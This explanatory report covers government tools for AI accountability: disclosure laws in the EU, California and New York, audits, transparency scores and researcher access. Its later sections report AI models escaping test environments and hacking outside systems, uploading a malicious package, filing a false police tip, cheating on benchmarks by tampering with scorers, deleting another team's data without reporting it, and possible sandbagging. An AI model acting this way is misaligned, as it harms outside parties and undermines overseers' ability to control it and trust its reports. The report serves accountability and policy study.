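# How governments can support AI accountability: transparency rules, research access and private assurance firms

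## What accountability requires and what a government can supply

AI accountability is the practice of making companies that build or use AI systems explain their conduct to outsiders who can check the explanation and impose consequences. It is hard mainly because developers know much more about their systems than anyone else, and customers, courts and regulators mostly see what developers choose to publish. Governments can narrow this gap by writing disclosure rules, paying for research tools, testing systems themselves, or developing a market of private firms that check them. Much of the debate in the field is about which of these to use and in what order.

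A case from Texas gives an idea of the problem. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' data in real time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. The two figures are the same number written in two ways.)

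A hospital, an insurer and a patient may all want to know whether the claim is true. The hospital wants the error rate on its own patients, the insurer wants to know how often an error will lead to a malpractice claim, and the patient wants to know whether the summary in their chart is right. None of them can easily find out. If the rate is per summary, being 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000 would require comparing about 300,000 summaries with the underlying records and finding no severe errors, which no single hospital will do before signing a contract.

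The Texas attorney general's office eventually alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The office relied on an ordinary consumer protection statute, as Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains, and the company paid nothing. The settlement of 18 September 2024 included disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

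### The accountability chain

Six months earlier the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had published a general account of what the hospitals were missing. The agency had asked the public 34 questions in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations, and nearly half of those were from industry. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. Information flows (documentation, disclosures and access to the system) support independent evaluations, which include audits and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Evaluations in turn inform consequences, which come from liability, regulation or the market.

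The chain rests on a definition from the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, whom Goodman cites. They define accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, in which the agent must justify its conduct and the forum asks questions and passes judgment. An agent that publishes a lot but answers to nobody is therefore transparent but not accountable or, in the words of the NTIA text, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

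Accountability fails if any link in the chain breaks. Evaluators can do little without information, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that outside auditing of AI needs data and computing power that private companies largely control. Governments can also withhold information. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI models, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders cannot judge what passing a test shows if they cannot see how the test works.

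If the information exists but nobody independent evaluates it, the public has only the developer's word. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims currently rest "entirely" on tests by the company or by assessors the company picked. "Entirely" slightly overstates it, since government bodies test some models too, but it fairly describes most of what buyers get to see.

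The last and least visible way accountability can fail is that an audit's findings have no consequences. If an auditor finds that the true error rate is fifty times the advertised one, but no law or contract imposes a consequence and no customer responds, the developer can ignore the report. The Texas settlement came fairly close to this. It included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, although its disclosure terms gave future buyers some information.

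Real cases don't always follow this chain, as Texas also shows. The attorney general there could both investigate and impose consequences, so the lack of an evaluation did not stop the case. But the attorney general acted when hospitals were already using the software, and can investigate only so many products. The usual reason for having separate evaluators is that they can examine products earlier and more often.

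### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people in the field use terms like "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which may make them meaningless. The differences matter because a law that requires one will not produce the others.

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system does, can do or causes. For example, doctors might compare a thousand AI summaries with the patients' records. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion. An auditor of Pieces might use the doctors' results, but would also ask how the company defined "severe", who counted the errors, and whether the advertised number followed from that count. Assurance is the wider activity of measuring and communicating how far an AI system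 can be trusted, and includes both evaluations and audits. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a system, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A certificate gives roughly a yes-or-no answer, whereas an audit report can include many pages of qualifications. Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels to grade that confidence.

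Checks also differ in who does them. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party check, someone with an interest in the system examines it, typically a customer such as the hospital. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result.

Goodman uses "second party" for an auditor the company has hired, while in ordinary commercial usage the same auditor is usually called a "third party". The NTIA glossary is not quite consistent about audits either. It says that entities can audit their own systems, but in the next sentence it reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. So when a developer announces a third-party audit, it is worth asking who chose and paid the auditor.

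### Six levers

A government can support AI accountability in several ways. It can order developers to publish documents or give them to an agency. It can help researchers get access to the model or the data as well as the company's description of them, and it can protect those who test in good faith from lawsuits. Evaluation is expensive, so a government can also supply test datasets, grants, computing power and other resources.

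A government's remaining options concern the evaluators. A hospital that cannot judge software probably cannot judge an AI auditor either, so a government can help by setting standards for auditors and having an authoritative body confirm that they are competent and impartial (accreditation). It can also create demand for audits through legal mandates, its own purchasing, or legal advantages for developers who pass. Or it can test systems with its own staff instead of relying on private auditors, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute do.

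Most of these measures address information and evaluation. To impose consequences, a government relies largely on existing tools, such as Texas's consumer protection law, and on the business a developer loses by failing an audit that customers care about.

The levers also depend on each other. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says the list of obligations in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, a rule that government may buy only audited systems requires auditors, and auditors need criteria to audit against.

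### The NTIA's eight recommendations and what followed

The NTIA sorted its advice to the federal government into guidance, support and regulation. All six levers appear in it in some form.

| No. | Group | Recommendation | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance | Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | Qualifying auditors |
| 2 | Guidance | Standardise disclosures, for instance as model cards or "nutrition labels" | Compelling disclosure |
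| 3 | Guidance | Work out how liability rules apply to AI | Creating demand |
| 4 | Support | Pay for people and tools, including a National AI Research Resource with computing power for researchers | Supplying resources, opening access |
| 5 | Support | Fund research on testing and evaluation | Supplying resources |
| 6 | Regulation | Require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed | Creating demand |
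| 7 | Regulation | Build capacity across sectors, such as registries of AI incidents and audits | Testing directly, compelling disclosure |
| 8 | Regulation | Require sound AI practices of contractors and grantees | Creating demand |

The advice built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). The recommendations have since had very different outcomes.

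Work on how to test AI has continued, which is decent progress on recommendation 5. The NTIA had welcomed the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute became CAISI, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on measuring AI security and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until March 2026. NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a system. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches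 AI Model Evaluation Program*.

It gets the government perhaps halfway to meeting recommendation 1, because guidance on running a test does not establish who is qualified to be an auditor. A Senate bill, the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance. As of February 2026, its only recorded action was its introduction on 31 July 2025, according to AIP's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025).

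At least one federal agency has proposed dropping an AI disclosure rule. Developers of certified health software must give detailed information about the predictive AI tools they supply with it, which regulators call a "model card", as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC, the federal health technology office, proposes to remove the model card requirement completely, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office's two reasons are that nobody has demonstrated that the cards are useful in the clinic and that removal fits the White House's deregulatory approach. The first reason is a serious one, because a card that no doctor reads does little for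 accountability, although a hospital's purchasing office or insurer might get more out of it than the doctor does.

The federal government dropped recommendation 6, mandatory evaluation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) and asks developers to submit advanced models for government review voluntarily. An earlier draft proposed review up to 90 days before release. After industry objected to the delay, the signed version cut this to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Legislatures elsewhere, including those of California, New York, Connecticut and the European Union, have taken up parts of the recommendation.

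CAISI is probably the closest match to the cross-sector capacity in recommendation 7. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which puts its independence in question.

### Engineers or auditors?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded the day the NTIA report appeared. In *NTIA’s AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, Omaar called the report's guidance and support recommendations useful and rejected only the regulatory ones. Omaar argued that American policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers, integrators and engineers, rather than divert the money for those hires to auditors and lawyers. Omaar also argued that voluntary frameworks would adapt faster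 as the technology changed.

The best reply is that auditors can help engineers sell their product. In *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, Davidson (2024), speaking as head of the NTIA, compared AI with company accounts. Outsiders can tell whether a company has the money it claims because there are accepted accounting practices and a system that accredits auditors and holds them responsible. Davidson said equivalent checks on AI would raise public and market confidence. In the hospital example, forty hospitals might be considering the same product. Each could try to check a 1-in-100,000 claim itself or take the vendor's word, and some might not buy. One credible audit could replace most of the duplicated checking, though each hospital would still want to see how the software performs on its own records. Hiring more engineers would improve the product but wouldn't give buyers a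 better reason to believe the vendor's number.

Neither Omaar nor Davidson quantified the costs or the gains, so their statements can't settle the dispute. Federal policy has largely matched Omaar's position since 2025, and in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still complained that companies test themselves or choose who tests them. This is some evidence that voluntary frameworks have not produced much independent checking on their own, but it doesn't show that a mandate would have.

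Omaar's objection is most persuasive if the audits themselves are poor, since then the money does go to paperwork. This is a real concern. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models (the most capable ones) at scale. Goodman conceded in 2024 that the supply of AI audits was too immature to require them for every high-risk system, and suggested delaying the requirements. But Goodman also expected "forcing functions" to help the supply mature faster, because firms would learn to audit AI once somebody had to hire them. The main disagreement between the two camps is whether demand can create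 competent auditors in this way, or whether a mandate that arrives too early mostly creates bad ones.

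## Transparency: what developers must disclose, and to whom

Legislatures have mostly started with the first step in accountability, requiring developers to disclose information. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such rules in force for AI models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

How much a developer will disclose depends partly on who receives it. Competitors and attackers can read anything on a public website, so developers have good reasons to keep what they publish there vague. A regulator can receive more detail in confidence, and may be able to demand the rest. An auditor usually needs material that no developer would publish, such as the exact test prompts, the raw results and a way to run the model, and normally gets it through a contract with the developer.

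Disclosures also differ in subject. Some describe a model, including its training data and test results. Others describe the company's practices, such as who can stop a release or how staff report a problem. Good information about one does not make up for missing information about the other. A developer could publish excellent test results for its current model but have no plan in case the next one fails the same tests.

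### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains that providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and use an official template to publish a summary of the training data, which is the only one of these disclosures the public is entitled to see.

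Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission, most of these providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the Code's safety chapter, which covers company practices as well as models, signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, and follow some provisions on external evaluators.

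The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The AI Office could only make requests in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to 高's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

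The AI Office began enforcement with requests for information rather than fines, sending the first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Commission still calls informal "compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice.

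### California and New York

One of California's two relevant laws, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing this risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

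SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation. In the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

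The other Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used for training, including whether these contain personal information or copyrighted material.

After amendments, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), the two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act differs mainly in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requiring large developers to register with a new state office, DIGIT. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds an audit duty and takes effect in 2027.

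| Law | Who must disclose | To the public | To the government | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Training-data summary | Documentation on request; for the most advanced models, also notification and serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
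| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Training-data summary | Nothing | $2,500 per violation | In force since January 2026; xAI has sued |
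| RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The penalties differ enormously. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe the EU up to €600 million. Under SB 53, the same company would risk $1 million per violation, or about half an hour's turnover. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines in New York that are not much larger. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency, so the attorney general would have to use the state's general Unfair Competition Law, which carries a $2,500 penalty.

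The developer xAI sued in federal court to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

### Checking a 99% refusal rate

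Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. That figure depends heavily on who wrote the requests and how hard they tried. If testers sent 1,000 blunt requests and the model complied with 10, the sampling error is fairly small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% for the failure rate. The bigger problem is that real attackers rephrase their requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So anyone checking the claim needs the requests, the number of attempts the testers made, their definition of a refusal, and the exact version they tested, including any filters that run outside the model.

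The public would get very little of this. AB 2013 and the EU's public summary concern training data, which is almost irrelevant here. Under SB 53, and from January under the RAISE Act, a refusal rate for questions about biological weapons might appear in the summary of the risk assessment, but the developer would not have to publish the prompts. A refusal rate for fraud or harassment wouldn't have to appear at all, because these harms don't meet the legal definition of catastrophic. People can also send the model their own requests and count the refusals. They would learn something about the model, but if they found a refusal rate of 96%, the developer could reply that their requests were different from the ones it used.

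Regulators in Brussels are in a much better position because the AI Office can demand the prompts and results, then get access to the model and repeat the test with harder prompts. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but gets no comparable power to test a model. DIGIT's role is likewise to register companies and receive their reports. California's attorney general could sue over a false claim about catastrophic risk and obtain the test records in court. To sue over a false claim about ordinary harms, the attorney general would need to use consumer protection law, as in the Texas hospital case. AB 2013 would not help a regulator with either claim.

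None of the four laws gives auditors a right to access the prompts or the model, so an auditor would need the developer's consent. SB 53 does require large developers to disclose publicly to what extent they used outside evaluators.

### How much companies disclose

Disclosure makes developers accountable only if they disclose the relevant information, the information is accurate, somebody can interpret it, and somebody acts on it.

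The best measurements of the first premise come from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers collected the information on the other six themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand, and companies could clarify their practices before the final scores.

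The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models. A model can do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

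Average scores fell in 2025 partly because the criteria were harder to meet. The researchers replaced many indicators that year and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages aren't directly comparable. But the change in companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which the new indicators could easily account for. It seems that transparency did not improve and that at least a few large companies became less transparent.

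Scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true.

All of this predates the two Californian laws and EU enforcement, and there is little evidence on compliance since then. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what three companies posted under AB 2013. OpenAI's document was short and general, and named sources such as "publicly available data". Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, but admitted that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anybody's personal data or copyright.

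An EU AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory data summary, and said smaller ones had sometimes been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). On 3 September 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 English documentation cards that mentioned the AI Act on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In 1,128 of them (81%), the mention was mostly a short statement about who is responsible for compliance, with nothing on how they comply. This suggests that many publishers respond to the Act with disclaimers. It doesn't give a compliance rate, because a publisher can follow the Act without naming it, and most people who upload to Hugging Face are not large providers.

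Even full compliance might not give people the facts they want, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, an illustrator may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her drawings. To find out, she would need to be able to submit a drawing and get a yes or no, but no current policy requires that. AB 2013 only entitles her to learn whether the datasets include copyrighted material, which she could already have guessed if the model was trained on most of the internet. The drafters originally required "a description" of the data, but softened this to "a high-level summary" after industry objected.

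### Accuracy, interpretation and action

Nutrition labels are a discouraging precedent for AI disclosure, though its supporters often make the comparison. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels.

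A developer's claims about its training data are harder to check than its claims about a model's behaviour. A regulator with access to the model can check a reported refusal rate by repeating the test. But an outsider who can only query the model can't tell whether the developer's list of sources is complete, because a model can memorise a text and never reproduce it. Laws about training data therefore seem to need inspection powers even more than laws about safety tests do, but AB 2013, California's training data law, has none.

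Employees can sometimes expose a false statement when outsiders can't. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, a complaint tool for the public, and a separate channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

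Ordinary consumers will not read developers' disclosures. American home buyers can face 50 disclosure forms for a federal loan, and these don't stop predatory lending. Shen and colleagues think disclosure rules should instead serve intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn the documents into something people can use. This seems right, but governments need experts too. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is probably enough to study a few models in depth, but not every frontier release.

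The weakest assumption behind disclosure rules is probably that somebody will act on the information. Customers can't punish a developer for training on copyrighted books if every good model was made that way. Companies may also respond to the rules in unhelpful ways. When US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk than under-reporting. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material looks somewhat similar. The incentives under AB 2013 are also perverse. A rational company might well stay silent and risk $2,500 per violation, because a frank disclosure could help a copyright plaintiff win a large sum.

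Defenders of SB 53 can answer that they meant disclosure only as a first step. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law, recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*: legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected, so the law should first produce evidence about risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

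This goal is more modest and more plausible. It depends little on consumer behaviour, since only legislators and regulators have to act. But they need accurate information about important events, and the incidents of 2026 were an early test of whether the law would provide it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said the gap was a mistake.

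Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and found no attempt to conceal it.

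On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune, the company took two months to detect and report the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

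SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of these. Its "critical safety incidents" are theft of model weights or loss of control, if either causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Claude cases, and by Anthropic's account there was no such deception. The RAISE Act would not have helped much either. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which describes the break-ins quite well. But it covers only attacks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

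Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It is debatable whether a break-in that did little damage counts as "serious". After the OpenAI case, 高 reports, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered the incident too minor to report, whether it reported late, or whether the AI Office knew and kept quiet.

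The false police tip raises a different problem, because Anthropic didn't notice it for weeks. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Replacing it with New York's 72 hours, or something even shorter, would have made no difference during those weeks. To shorten the delay, a law would have to require developers to log what their agents do outside the company and search the logs regularly. None of the laws discussed here clearly requires this for minor incidents.

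A lower reporting threshold would give regulators more reports to sort through. If a company's agents took ten million actions on outside websites every day and one in a million went wrong, a rule to report everything would produce ten reports a day from that company alone, most of them trivial. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the main choices California still has to make. A sensible compromise might be to require companies to quickly notify anyone outside the company whom an incident affects, and to periodically send the regulator a log of the cases that did no harm. Under such a rule, the Philadelphia police would have heard within days of discovery, and the state would have seen whether similar cases were accumulating.

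The public learned about the Claude cases because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish what it found. Anthropic deserves credit for this, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations as a result. But voluntary disclosure is a poor basis for comparing developers, because one that never searched its logs would have had nothing to announce and would have looked safer.

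### Confidentiality and tiered disclosure

Developers object that disclosure can do harm. In its lawsuit, xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that it mostly benefits competitors because consumers can't do much with the information. Another objection is that a full account of how a model's safeguards failed would show others how to make them fail again.

Both objections have some force against publishing everything, but they are much weaker against giving different audiences different amounts of detail. In the refusal example, the developer could publish the number and type of requests, who wrote them, how many attempts the testers made, and the result. None of this would help an attacker much. The regulator could also see the prompts and the successful attacks, and an auditor could have all of this plus access to the model. Keeping the prompts out of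 public view also makes the test better, because developers can't easily train their models to pass it.

Existing laws already keep some information from the public. The EU AI Office receives technical documentation that the public never sees. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports under the RAISE Act are exempt from New York's public records law, an exemption that Bot Mutiny criticizes.

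Under a tiered system, however, if only the state sees the reports, the public has to trust it to read them and act, and cannot tell if it does neither. A simple remedy would be to publish the number and type of incidents promptly, and the details once the developer has fixed the flaw. California has chosen a weaker rule, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports each year from 2027. Since only a handful of companies are large enough for most of SB 53's duties to apply to them, readers will either guess which company each entry describes or find the summary too general to be useful.

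## Access to models for outside researchers

Researchers who doubt a developer's description of its model can test the model themselves, but their findings depend on how much access they have. Most have no more access than an ordinary customer does. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and the public rarely sees the terms on which developers grant more access.

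### Degrees of access

Researchers with black-box access can only send queries to a model and read the answers. White-box access also lets them see the calculations inside the model and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. In practice, there are other levels of access too.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
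|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the chatbot or app as customers do | What do ordinary users get? | Whether a result comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests by software, often to a fixed version | How often does the model fail, and on which prompts? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | Query a model that has no refusal training and no filters | What is the model able to do? | Whether it is holding back |
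| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | How easily could someone strip the safeguards or bring out a hidden ability? | What happens inside the model |
| Weights and internals | Read and alter the model's calculations | What causes a behaviour? Does the model recognise tests? | How the company trained the model and how it uses it |
| Contextual information | Read training records and internal test results, interview staff | Did the developer test properly and report everything? | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |

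Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't give meaningful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If a researcher asks the public chatbot for help and gets a refusal, that doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a model that lacks the knowledge and a model whose safeguards block it from sharing the knowledge can give the same answer. Ten thousand requests through the API would give a better estimate of how often the safeguards fail, but still wouldn't show what the model could do without them.

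With access to a version of the model that has no safeguards, the researcher can give it a virology exam and compare its score with experts' scores. If it does badly, the claim looks much more credible. But the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the researcher may have prompted it poorly. The researcher can check for both by fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers. The developer's records might also show that the developer ran the same exam five times and published the lowest score, which the researcher could not discover by querying the model.

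Levels of access can't always be ranked from least to most. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its internals, but they may know almost nothing about its training data. An auditor might have access to staff and documents but not to the weights.

The timing of access also matters. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before customers see it. Apollo concludes that evaluators should work inside the company with an employee's access. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit commercially from this arrangement, but its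 point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

### What queries alone can show

Black-box tests can still reveal a lot. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

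Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tester has to build the environment, run the agent in it and record what the agent does, none of which requires looking inside the model.

The result is useful because buyers could hardly have guessed it. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so the developer's name is a poor guide to whether a model will cheat. A good score on one test also doesn't imply a good score on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

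The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be nearly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra or clearly worse. But an error of a few percentage points can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%.

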